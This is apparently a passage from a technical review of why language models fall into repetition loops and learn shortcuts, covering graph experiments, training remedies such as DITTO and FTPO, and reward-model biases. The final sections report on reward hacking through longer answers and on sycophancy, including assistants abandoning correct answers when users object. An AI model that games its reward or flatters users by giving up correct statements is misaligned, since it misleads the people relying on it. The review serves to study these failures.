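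Whether this is a shortcut depends on whether we test the whole model or only the lookup rule. The whole model fails on new graphs from the training distribution, so it doesn't meet Geirhos and colleagues' definition. The lookup rule meets it if we treat it as a rule for the later tokens, because it's right as long as the preceding tokens are correct but leads to the wrong goal after a wrong first step.

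The output is a valid path to the wrong place, with no repetition. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but have not tested, that something similar happens with stories, where a writer has to plan the backstory that will resolve a conflict before introducing the conflict. A model trained with teacher forcing may learn to write a resolution from the text before it without learning to plan that text.

### From a hard step to a loop

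Pipis and colleagues extended the star graph by adding an easy alternative to the hard action. In a proof, the hard action might be taking the next logical step and the easy one restating a known fact. Their Proposition 3.1 gives the probabilities a model will learn if it can't tell which hard action is correct.

There are $n$ equally common kinds of context. In contexts of kind $i$, the training data take the correct action $a_i$ with probability $1-p$ and the easy action $a_0$ with probability $p$. The model can't tell the kinds apart, so it has to use the same probabilities $q_0, q_1, \dots, q_n$ in all of them. Its average loss is

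$$L = -p \log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_i$$

The probabilities must add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't reduce the loss, so the marginal benefit must be the same for every action. If we call this common value $\mu$, then

$$\frac{p}{q_0} = \mu \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1-p}{n\,q_i} = \mu$$

This gives $q_0 = p/\mu$ and $q_i = (1-p)/(n\mu)$. All the probabilities together come to $1/\mu$, so $\mu$ must be 1, and the solution is

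$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

Suppose the data take the easy action with probability 0.3 and the correct one with probability 0.7:

| Hard actions the model can't tell apart | Probability of each | Probability of the easy action | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | the correct action |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | one of the two hard actions |
| 3 | 0.233 | 0.30 | the easy action |
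| 5 | 0.14 | 0.30 | the easy action |

With two candidates, greedy decoding still picks a hard action and is right half the time. With three, it picks the easy action. In general, it picks the easy action when the number of candidates $n$ is greater than $(1-p)/p$, which is 2.33 here.

The model assigns the easy action a probability of 0.3, the same as in the data. Sampling at temperature 1 would choose it 30% of the time, but greedy decoding chooses it every time. If the easy action leads back to the same decision, a greedily decoded model that uses only its current position will loop forever. A transformer also has information about its earlier visits, so Pipis and colleagues needed an experiment to find out whether it would loop.

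### The graph experiments

They put a start node in front of the star's centre and generated random walks. At each node, the walk moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and went back to the start with probability 0.3. They then trained a transformer with about 85 million parameters on two million of these walks. The figures below come from a corrected version of the paper, for which they fixed an error in how the code handled padding and retrained the models.

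With five long paths, the calculation gives a probability of 0.14 for each path and 0.3 for going back. Under greedy decoding, the model did tend to move back and forth between the start and the centre. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing a path. Some walks eventually escaped the loop, so the model's choices depended at least partly on its earlier steps. With shorter paths, the first step was easier to learn, and the same network was almost perfectly accurate and rarely looped.

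A network can also fail to learn the step because it's too small. On the shorter paths, in a version with more node labels, a one-layer network using greedy decoding went back from the centre to the start an average of 53 times. A two-layer network did so 10 times on average, and a twelve-layer network never did. This agrees with the lower loop rates of larger models on AIME problems.

Raising the temperature broke the loops, but the model still hadn't learned the missing step. Pipis and colleagues tested this by training a model on walks that sometimes included a wrong path. At a temperature of 1, accuracy rose from near zero to 72%, but the model's walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a model that had learned the training distribution perfectly.

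They also looked for the mechanism in a real reasoning model, OpenThinker3-1.5B. Starting from the point where this student model got stuck on the letter-pairing problem, they sampled 50 continuations each from the student and its teacher at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5, as judge, found a key insight in one of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's. The student clearly gave less probability to useful steps, as the proposition would predict, but this is only one problem, and nobody has identified the actions that the student was failing to tell apart.

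### Loops without a hard step

Pipis and colleagues found a second cause of loops in a version of the task with nothing hard to learn. The training walk took one of the five paths at random, followed it to the end, and returned to the start if it hadn't reached the goal. A perfect model would give each path a probability of 0.2 every time.

The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, and a path that was too probable on one visit to the centre tended to be too probable on the next, so greedy decoding kept choosing it. On average, the model took its most-visited path 11.8 times, and it found the goal in only 44% of cases. At the higher temperatures tested, accuracy was about 99%.

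One possible explanation is that the model's earlier choice of path is in its context and makes it more likely to take that path again. To check this, the researchers looked at the second-ranked path, which greedy decoding doesn't take. It was the same on consecutive visits 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the top-ranked path. If errors were independent from one visit to the next, both figures should be around 20%. The persistence must therefore come at least partly from what the model has learned.

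Changing the training walks removed these loops. In the new walks, the probability of choosing a path fell from 0.2 to 0.1 once it had been tried, and the untried paths shared the difference, so after one attempt each of the other four had a probability of 0.225. Errors of 0.05 are too small to make the tried path more likely than an untried one, and the model trained on these walks never repeated a path under greedy decoding.

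Pipis and colleagues attribute these loops to errors in learning, but greedy decoding also contributes. A perfect model would give all five paths equal probability. If the decoder always broke the tie the same way, it would keep taking the same path and find the goal 20% of the time, which is worse than the trained model's 44%.

The two causes can also combine. In another version with ten paths, the training walk took the correct one with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. Suppose the model can't tell the paths apart at first and tries a wrong one. When it returns, it can recognise that path from the text so far, and its best estimate of the path's probability is 0.125. The other nine share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each, so the path that just failed is now the most probable choice. The trained model looped heavily under greedy decoding and found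 the goal in 15% of cases, and Pipis and colleagues offer this calculation as a possible explanation.

### Repetition as a cue

In the first graph experiment, the probability of going back stayed roughly constant during a loop when the training walks sometimes tried wrong paths. Real language models, however, become more certain as they repeat themselves. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this by making one training example in 1,000 an endless loop between the start and the centre. The probability of going back then rose towards 1 as the loop continued.

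A few looping examples are enough because an ordinary walk rarely repeats the same trip many times. An ordinary walk goes from the start to the centre and back with probability 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, so six such trips in a row have a probability of 0.21⁶, or about 0.00009. A looping example has a probability of 0.001 and always contains six such trips. After six trips, a looping example is therefore more than ten times as likely as an ordinary walk, and the best prediction is another trip. This weakens the argument that repetition is too rare in the training text to matter, because the best prediction depends on how often a passage that has already repeated several times goes on repeating.

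Models may learn a milder form of the same rule from ordinary text. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports word counts from 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again, so a model can lower its loss by raising the probability of earlier words. Yan and colleagues conclude that maximum-likelihood training causes this behaviour, but they inferred this from matching trends and did not train models on text without the pattern.

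Repeating even part of a sentence can make a model more likely to continue the pattern. Repeating "Answer is A" in the context of LLaMA-7B raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. When only two tokens of a sentence stayed fixed and the others were replaced with new random tokens in each copy, the first fixed token still made the second more probable, and the effect grew with the number of copies. The effect was stronger in larger models and strongest when the two tokens were adjacent.

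This helps the model to answer in the same format as any solved examples in its prompt, but it can also create a shortcut. Yan and colleagues gave a model five solved multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and rearranged the options so that the right answer was always D. Compared with five ordinary examples, these raised accuracy from 60% to 77% on new questions whose answer was D and lowered it from 64% to 58% on the others. The test contained equal numbers of each answer, so overall accuracy barely changed (63.2% against 62.8%) and would have hidden the bias. The planted triggers in Tang and colleagues' prompts may have worked in a similar way.

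### Where shortcuts and loops meet

Xu and colleagues called copying a shortcut, and it fits the definition quite well. Copying lowers the loss on human writing, including writing the model has never seen, because people repeat words. It fails when the earlier text is the model's own repetition. The same learned rule can then pull a multiple-choice answer towards D or keep a loop going.

However, most of the shortcuts in earlier sections can't cause a loop. BERT chose only one label for each HANS item. A model that infers a birthplace from a surname writes a false sentence, but that mistake doesn't make it repeat the sentence. A loop requires an easy action that brings the model back to a similar decision, such as the restating and backtracking that reasoning models learn from their training data.

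A model can also loop without having learned a shortcut. Proposition 3.1 only requires that the model can't identify the right step. The Clever Hans cheat is one possible reason for this, but the one-layer network looped on a task that a larger network learned with the same training method, so its size was the obstacle. The version with five equally good paths had no hard step.

This distinction affects what a higher temperature can achieve. At a temperature of 1, the model's walks were about as long as a perfect model's when there were five equally good paths (29.6 tokens against 29.9), but 2.7 times as long when there was a hard step. Unlearned steps may therefore partly explain why distilled reasoning models still write longer answers than their teachers at high temperatures, although smaller models could write more for other reasons.

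## Training experiments: changing the data or the objective to reduce repetition

Researchers disagree about whether repetition comes from the training text or from the trained network. Some think models repeat themselves because people do, so training on less repetitive text should reduce looping. Fu and colleagues' inflow theory is an example, since it attributes repetition to language itself. Others think the cause is a copying mechanism inside the network, in which case two networks trained on the same text may behave differently. Both explanations could be right, since a network might develop such a mechanism only if copying helps it predict its training text. Testing them requires changing either the text or the network while keeping the other fixed.

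### Sorting the training text

In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on text with different amounts of repetition. They used five collections: Wikipedia articles, web pages, court opinions, medical papers and scientific preprints. They ranked the passages in each collection by their share of duplicate word pairs, cut the ranking into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained one model on each part. All the models for a collection then continued the same test passages using greedy decoding.

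Within every collection, models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text. They also amplified the repetition more than tenfold. But training text with the same amount of repetition led to different results in different collections, so the amount of repetition alone doesn't determine the outcome. Sorting text by repetition also changes its other features. A passage that repeats many word pairs may be a table of sports results, with a small vocabulary and very regular sentences, and those features might cause looping too.

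Before any fine-tuning, 48% of the word pairs in text generated by the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 were duplicates. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, reduced this to 15%, while fine-tuning on Wikipedia sentences in the same format raised it to 54%. Alpaca contains about half as much repetition as the Wikipedia set (5.5% against 10.3%), and Li and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chat models rarely loop. However, Alpaca also differs from Wikipedia in many other ways, including how it trains a model to respond to a prompt, so the test can't isolate the effect of repetition in the data.

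### Hiding repeated words during training

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues kept the training text unchanged but restricted the network's attention to earlier tokens. For each pair of tokens that occurred more than once in a passage, they hid all its occurrences from attention with probability 0.6, choosing separately for each layer of the network. In a passage that mentions "two rows" of buttons twice, for instance, the network often had to predict the later words without attending to either mention. As a control, they trained other models with the same number of randomly chosen tokens hidden. They hid nothing when the models generated text.

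The table gives the share of duplicate 4-grams under greedy decoding.

| Collection | Human text | Ordinary training | Random tokens hidden | Repeated pairs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.3% | 32.6% | 22.7% | 2.1% |
| Court opinions | 0.5% | 42.2% | 27.8% | 3.5% |
| Web pages | 0.6% | 67.9% | 52.3% | 11.1% |

Hiding random tokens produced roughly a third of the reduction, so the rest depended on which tokens the researchers hid. The training text and the loss were the same throughout. This is good evidence that learning to rely on repeated words causes much of the looping, at least in small models under greedy decoding. It doesn't show that the cause is the text rather than the network, because the experiment also interfered with the network, which would learn to copy by attending to earlier occurrences.

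Hiding repeated words during training raised perplexity on Wikipedia from 22.0 to 28.3, while hiding random tokens raised it only to 23.5. To find out why, Li and colleagues classified 300 repeated word pairs. About half were grammatical, a quarter were closely tied to the subject of the article, and a quarter were set phrases such as "pair of". When they hid the earlier occurrences from an ordinary GPT-2 model, only the subject words became noticeably less probable. An article about a species of lobster has to keep naming it, and a model without access to the earlier mentions will predict the name less well.

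Pipis and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment, in which they added a few endless loops to the training walks and repetition began to reinforce itself. Because they changed only the data, the result shows that the loops caused the effect, but only in a small network trained on artificial walks. To extend this to large language models, we would need to know how often ordinary training text contains passages that repeat many times, and whether a large model learns the same behavior from them.

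### The same text, different models

In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (September 2026), Nicolás Vera Zúñiga compared 17 existing models instead of training his own. He gave each model two random tokens, added its most probable next token, dropped the oldest of the three, and repeated the process with the remaining two. Some of these sequences end in one token repeating forever, such as a line break. He ran each model from 96 starting pairs and measured the share that ended this way.

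Several of the models were trained on the same dataset, The Pile. Among those with about 150 million parameters, 43% of starts ended at a self-repeating token in Pythia, compared with 5% in GPT-Neo and none in RWKV or Mamba. Pythia and GPT-Neo are both transformers from the same laboratory, so network type alone doesn't explain the difference. The gap between these two also held across sizes, with a share of 37% to 80% in four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters and at most about 5% in three GPT-Neo models with up to 2.7 billion.

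The two families often reached the same token. In six of these seven models, sequences most often reached the line break, but the GPT-Neo models then moved on to other tokens. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text determines where the sequences go, and something else about the network determines whether they stay there.

He also compared Pythia-410M with a version trained on a deduplicated copy of The Pile and found little difference (46% against 43%). He notes that the deduplicated copy is smaller, so training went through it almost one and a half times, which puts some repetition back. Deduplication also removes near-copies of whole documents, whereas Li and colleagues measured repetition within a passage. The comparison is therefore a weak test of their explanation.

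The study shows that the same text and a similar number of parameters can produce different behaviour on this measure. Vera Zúñiga says that a comparison of finished models can't refute an experiment that changed the training. The families also differ in their tokenisers, training schedules and other choices, so he can't say which difference matters. No one has established how his measure relates to loops in generated text. In related work, he found that adding nine tokens of context could change a model's result completely.

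He also cites a 2026 study by Aoyama and Wilcox in which the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determined whether the network formed copying circuits. If that is right, the two explanations describe different stages of one process, but they still don't explain why similar text leads to different copying behaviour in different models.

### Penalising words that have already appeared

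Another approach is to change the loss. In 2019, Welleck and colleagues argued that maximum-likelihood training was itself at fault and proposed unlikelihood training, which adds a penalty for giving high probability to unwanted tokens:

$$L_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\bigl(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The set $C_t$ contains every token that has appeared in the passage so far, except the true next token, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 1$, an earlier token adds 2.3 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and 0.1 if the model gives it a probability of 0.1. Because the true next token is exempt, the model can still learn to repeat a word where a human writer did.

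This version uses only human text, which rarely loops. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a second stage, in which the model generated 100 tokens by greedy decoding from a 50-token opening, and the loss penalised each token that belonged to a repeated phrase. This stage lasted only 1,500 updates, about half of which used the earlier loss to preserve the model's general ability.

One experiment used a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikitext-103. Under greedy decoding, the share of duplicate 4-grams fell from 44.2% with ordinary training to 28.3% with the first penalty and 5.8% with both penalties, compared with 0.6% in human text. Perplexity rose slightly, from 25.6 to 26.7. Applying only the second stage to an existing GPT-2 model reduced its duplicate 4-grams from 50.6% to 4.2%.

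Crowd workers preferred text from the model trained with both penalties to text from an ordinary model in 82% of comparisons when both models used beam search. When the ordinary model used top-p sampling instead, they preferred the penalty-trained model's text in 59% of comparisons, which could be due to chance. However, a small group of language researchers preferred it in 83% of cases in the same comparison.

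These experiments show that a penalty can reduce repetition, but not that the ordinary loss causes it, since a penalty can suppress a behaviour whatever its origin. The model that received only the second stage had almost the same perplexity as the ordinary one (25.4 against 25.6) but less than a third as many duplicate 4-grams, so a good score on the ordinary loss is weak evidence of how a model will behave under greedy decoding. Li and colleagues' models also trained on the ordinary loss, but they repeated little once the researchers had hidden the repeated pairs, so the loss alone isn't enough to cause repetition.

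Li and colleagues argue that several earlier remedies work because they stop models from learning to repeat. The evidence is fairly clear for Fu and colleagues' method, which merges high-inflow word pairs. Merging only the pairs that recur within a passage resulted in 27.1% duplicate 4-grams, about the same as merging all of them (28.4%). Merging an equally large random selection raised the rate to 37.6%, from 32.6% with no merging.

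The evidence is weaker for ScaleGrad, a method related to unlikelihood training that favours words not yet used. Applying it to all earlier words reduced duplicate 4-grams from 32.6% to 4.4%. Applying it only to repeated words, a fifth of the total, reduced them to 6.9%, and applying it to the same number of randomly chosen words reduced them to 10.9%. Targeting repeated words clearly worked better than choosing words at random, but the random version still removed two thirds of the repetition.

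### Training on artificial loops

Xu and colleagues aimed at self-reinforcement directly. Their method, DITTO, takes a sentence from the training text and pastes copies of it one after another until they fill the model's context. It then trains the model to give each copy a lower probability than the one before. If $p_n$ is the probability of a token in copy $n$, the loss for that token is

$$L = -\log\bigl(1 - |p_n - \lambda\, p_{n-1}|\bigr)$$

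Training treats $p_{n-1}$ as a fixed number, so it can't reduce the loss by changing the probability in the earlier copy. For continuing Wikipedia articles, the researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.5. If "oranges" has a probability of 0.8 in one copy, the loss is lowest when its probability is 0.4 in the next and 0.2 in the one after. For summarising news articles, where repetition is less of a problem, a milder value of 0.9 worked better.

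Half of the fine-tuning used these artificial loops and half used ordinary text, so the model could still learn to repeat names and set phrases. Xu and colleagues compared the methods on Wikitext-103 under greedy decoding. MAUVE automatically measures how closely a set of machine-written texts resembles human-written ones, and the best score is 1.

| Training | Duplicate 4-grams | Duplicate sentences | Perplexity | MAUVE |
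|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.7 | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, first penalty | 28.3% | 7.4% | 27.0 | 0.57 |
| Unlikelihood, both penalties | 7.6% | 0.05% | 26.0 | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.9% | 24.3 | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – | – |

Unlikelihood training with both penalties removed the most repetition, but Xu and colleagues found that the resulting text often had little to do with the opening. Crowd workers preferred DITTO's text in 65% of comparisons between the two methods. A low repetition score therefore doesn't guarantee a better continuation.

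The researchers then repeated their self-reinforcement test on the trained models. With unlikelihood training, a pasted sentence still became more probable with each copy, while with DITTO its probability fell quickly. The same kind of network can thus learn to make a sentence less probable as it repeats, although the test closely resembled DITTO's training data.

Comparing the two methods also helps distinguish entering a loop from staying in one. Unlikelihood training almost eliminated duplicate sentences without removing self-reinforcement, so it probably worked mainly by keeping the model from starting to repeat. DITTO reversed self-reinforcement, yet 22% of the 4-grams in its output were still duplicates, so much of the shorter repetition must have another source.

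The size of the benefit depends on the set-up. When Li and colleagues tested DITTO on their smaller model, duplicate 4-grams fell only from 32.6% to 28.3%. The first unlikelihood penalty reduced them to 22.9%, about the same as hiding random tokens. The choice of decoder matters even more. Top-p sampling had already brought Xu and colleagues' untreated model close to human text, so a new loss had little room to improve it. Interest in training remedies has since revived because reasoning models can loop even when sampling.

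### Final Token Preference Optimization

A recent remedy, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), began as a way to remove overused words and phrases from stories. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) found in *Antislop* that the name "Elara" was over 85,000 times more common in stories by Google's Gemma 3 12B than in human writing. They built training examples that stop just before an overused word. One stops after "Once upon a time, Princess", with "Elara" as the rejected token and "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde" as the chosen alternatives.

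In July 2026, Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* applied the method to loops, under the name Antidoom. A model first answers prompts that tend to cause looping. A detector looks for text that repeats at least four times and covers at least 60 characters, then finds the first token of the first repeat, where the model starts to copy itself. That token becomes the rejected one, and up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's own predictions for that position become the chosen ones.

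The loss works on the model's raw scores. Let $r$ be the rejected token, $C$ the set of chosen tokens, and $\Delta_c = z_c - z_r$ the lead of a chosen token's score over the rejected token's. In the version that the developers of the Jais 3 models used, the first part of the loss is

$$L_{\text{pref}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} w_c \ln\bigl(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon - \Delta_c}\bigr), \qquad w_c = \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{\varepsilon - \Delta_c}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)$$

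with $\varepsilon$ = 2. Suppose "Wait" would start a loop and "Therefore" is an alternative. If the score of "Therefore" is 1 lower, the lead is −1, and this alternative contributes 3.05 before averaging. If its score is 1 higher, it contributes 0.66. Once its lead reaches 2, it contributes nothing, and training stops pushing.

A second part of the loss keeps the rest of the distribution in place:

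$$L_{\text{tether}} = \lambda \,\operatorname*{mean}_{v \notin T} \bigl(z_v - z_v^{\text{ref}}\bigr)^2 + \lambda_t \,\operatorname*{mean}_{v \in T} \max\bigl(|z_v - z_v^{\text{ref}}| - \tau,\, 0\bigr)^2$$

Here $T$ contains the rejected and chosen tokens, and $z^{\text{ref}}$ is a token's score before training. The objective penalizes any change in the scores of tokens outside $T$. Scores of tokens in $T$ can change by up to $\tau$ = 0.5 without penalty, and the objective penalizes further changes less heavily ($\lambda_t$ = 0.05, compared with $\lambda$ = 0.4 for tokens outside $T$).

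The better-known alternative is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred response more probable relative to a rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as the reference. Paech and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B with both methods on the same pairs. FTPO removed 83% to 92% of the unwanted phrases, and writing quality, as judged by GPT-5, stayed within 1% of the original. DPO removed 80% to 82%, and quality fell by 6 to 15 points. The comparison covered phrases in stories and did not test loops. *DeLoop* (2026) uses DPO to train agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, to choose a different action over one that continues a loop.

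### Results from Liquid AI

Liquid AI reports that the loop rate on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 10.2% to 1.4% for an early checkpoint of its own LFM2.5-2.6B, and from 22.9% to 1% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. Benchmark scores rose for both models. The company made all these measurements itself, and Samuel Paech, *Antislop*'s lead author, wrote its account of them.

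Before training, the LFM model scored better at higher temperatures, where it looped less. After training, both models did best at low temperatures and got worse as the temperature approached 1. Liquid AI infers that reasoning models may seem to benefit from a high temperature mainly because it prevents loops. If this holds for other models, training them not to loop would let them run at lower temperatures, where they make fewer random mistakes.

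Training for too long often created new loops, so Liquid AI stops early. It also limits how often common tokens such as "Wait" and "So" appear as rejected tokens, because suppressing them too strongly harms reasoning. A second round of training sometimes helps, because other tokens can start loops once the first ones become less likely.

The company explains loops partly by overtrained tokens, which a model falls back on when it is uncertain. In the LFM checkpoint, the most common first token of a repeat was "the", at 11.4%, followed by "So", "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But". However, "the" is one of the most common words in English and would probably rank first in any part of the text. To support the explanation, we would need to compare how often each token starts a loop with how often it appears elsewhere. The training results show that changing the model's preferences at these positions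 prevents many loops, but not why the model had those preferences.

### A larger test in Jais 3

*Jais 3* (2026) describes another developer's test of FTPO, again on its own models. A team from the Institute of Foundation Models, Cerebras Systems and Inception built six Arabic-centred models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. The team applied FTPO after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses, and before reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for answers that pass automatic checks. Each model trained on roughly 11,000 examples taken from its own loops.

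The team then measured loop rates on 3,061 prompts not used to collect those examples. Each model answered every prompt at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, with a limit of 22,000 tokens per answer. The table gives the average over the three temperatures.

| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After FTPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 16.5% | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
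| 3.7 billion | 9.1% | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | 10.3% | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32 billion | 4.0% | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36 billion | 5.5% | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375 billion | 3.9% | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Average | 8.2% | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

FTPO reduced looping in every model, by a factor of 3 in the largest and 26 in the smallest. Before FTPO, the 7-billion-parameter model looped on 18.8% of its answers at a temperature of 0.1 and 7.7% at 0.6. Afterwards, the rate was below 2% at all three temperatures and rose slightly with temperature instead of falling. These results are stronger evidence for the remedy than those from Liquid AI's two models, because they cover a much wider range of model sizes and use separate test prompts. The two developers' after-treatment rates aren't directly comparable because their prompts differ.

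Supervised fine-tuning increased looping in all six models, so a training stage can make the problem worse. It is unclear which part of the fine-tuning was responsible, because the data mixed Arabic instructions, long documents, code, mathematics and records of agents at work.

The results in the final column can't be credited to FTPO alone. During reinforcement learning, mathematics and code answers that reached the length limit received no reward, and answers to instruction-following tasks lost reward for repetition. Reinforcement learning alone may have removed many loops, but the comparison doesn't include a model trained with reinforcement learning and without FTPO.

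The team also used the same detector to build the training examples and to count the remaining loops, so a model could appear fixed if it started repeating itself in a way the detector misses. This has happened with another method. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* reports that editing single neurons reduced verbatim loops in larger models, but many of the failures turned into endless self-correction. However, FTPO raised the 7-billion-parameter Jais model's average score on Arabic benchmarks by about two points, which suggests that at least some answers that would have looped now reached a correct conclusion.

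FTPO's effect may not survive all further training. The Jais models started from K2 Horizon, whose small models had already gone through a short FTPO stage. After continued pretraining, mostly to improve its Arabic, the 0.9-billion-parameter model looped in 30% of its test answers, and the team had to apply FTPO again. *Jais 3* doesn't list a rate for the original K2 Horizon model, so we can't tell how much looping had returned.

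## Training experiments: shortcuts learned from human preferences

Developers of chat models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback to teach a model which answers people prefer, since predicting existing text doesn't teach this. People compare answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model can learn to produce any feature that tends to accompany preferred answers, whether or not that feature makes an answer better.

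### How a reward model learns a cue

The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred one. The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $R(x,y)$, and the two scores determine the predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}}$$

If the scores are 2 and 1, this probability is 0.73. The loss is then 0.31 if the person preferred the first answer and 1.31 if they preferred the second. As with next-token prediction, the loss doesn't depend on why the model predicted the preference correctly.

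Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs, and the reward model has learned only to detect which answer is longer. It minimises its loss by scoring the longer one 0.23 higher. During reinforcement learning, longer answers receive that bonus on every prompt, including those where people would have preferred the shorter one, so a slight majority in the data consistently pushes the language model towards longer answers.

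BERT's word-overlap rule failed visibly only when researchers wrote sentences that broke it. Reinforcement learning can produce cases that break a shortcut without researchers writing them, because training keeps moving the language model towards whatever scores highest. Developers usually slow this by subtracting a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the starting model.

### Longer answers

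In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward comes from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to open questions, Stack uses upvotes from technical question sites, and RLCD contains dialogues in which a program generated both the better and the worse answer.

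One study sorted answers into groups by length, each 20 tokens wide, and compared each group's average score before and after training. In a hypothetical example, short answers score 1 and long ones score 2, both before and after training. If training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%, the overall average rises from 1.2 to 1.8. Length explains the whole gain, because neither group's score has improved.

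The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length and peaks at a chosen target, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. The last two columns of the table show how often simulated annotators (language models used in place of people) preferred each trained model to the starting model.

| Preferences | Longer answer preferred in the data | Average tokens, before and after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Wins, learned reward | Wins, length-only reward |
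|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers after training were as short as the answers before training. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, answers averaged only 120 tokens and the share rose to 15%, which is still small. On Stack, the starting answers were already near the length limit, so there was less to gain by writing more.

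The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three sets. The simulated annotators may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer text on WebGPT and RLCD yet won only 48% and 52% of comparisons, respectively. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty discourages repetitive padding, so a model that has to write more learns to add description.

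To weaken the length cue, the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 62%, but the language model trained with it wrote shorter answers (148 tokens) than it had before that training, and beat the standard version in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, accuracy fell to 53%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, balancing only reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.67 to 0.62. The reward models had low confidence on most training pairs, and their confident predictions mostly favored the longer answer, even when that was wrong. This resembles gradient starvation, though the researchers didn't measure gradients.

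Newer reward models have largely lost the bias toward long answers, and some are biased against them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise right answer (171 words) and a wordy version of the right answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model should prefer the right answer to the wrong one equally often whether the right answer is concise or wordy. The oldest of the five favoured the wordy version, but several newer ones penalised it, so a right answer could score lower than a wrong one because it was long.

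Less biased reward models haven't clearly made chatbots briefer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) presents a benchmark of questions that need only short answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the best overall score, ahead of GPT-5. Newer models tended to have more excess length, but the correlation was weak (0.21). Other kinds of reward can also favour length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study of training with checklists in which 90% of the weight went to things an answer should include, and longer answers met more of those criteria.

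### Agreement with the user

A sycophantic model seeks the user's approval even when this makes its answer worse, for instance by abandoning a correct statement when the user objects. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found this behaviour in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user responded to its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

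To find out whether human preferences reward agreement, the researchers analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used these comparisons to predict which answer people had preferred. The statistical model was right 71% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

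They then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored an answer that endorsed the misconception above a plain correction 95% of the time. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of agreement, because the plain corrections gave no explanation, while each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also preferred the explained correction overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

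As Claude 2 was trained against this reward model with reinforcement learning, it became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake. But when the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so the reward model wasn't the only source.

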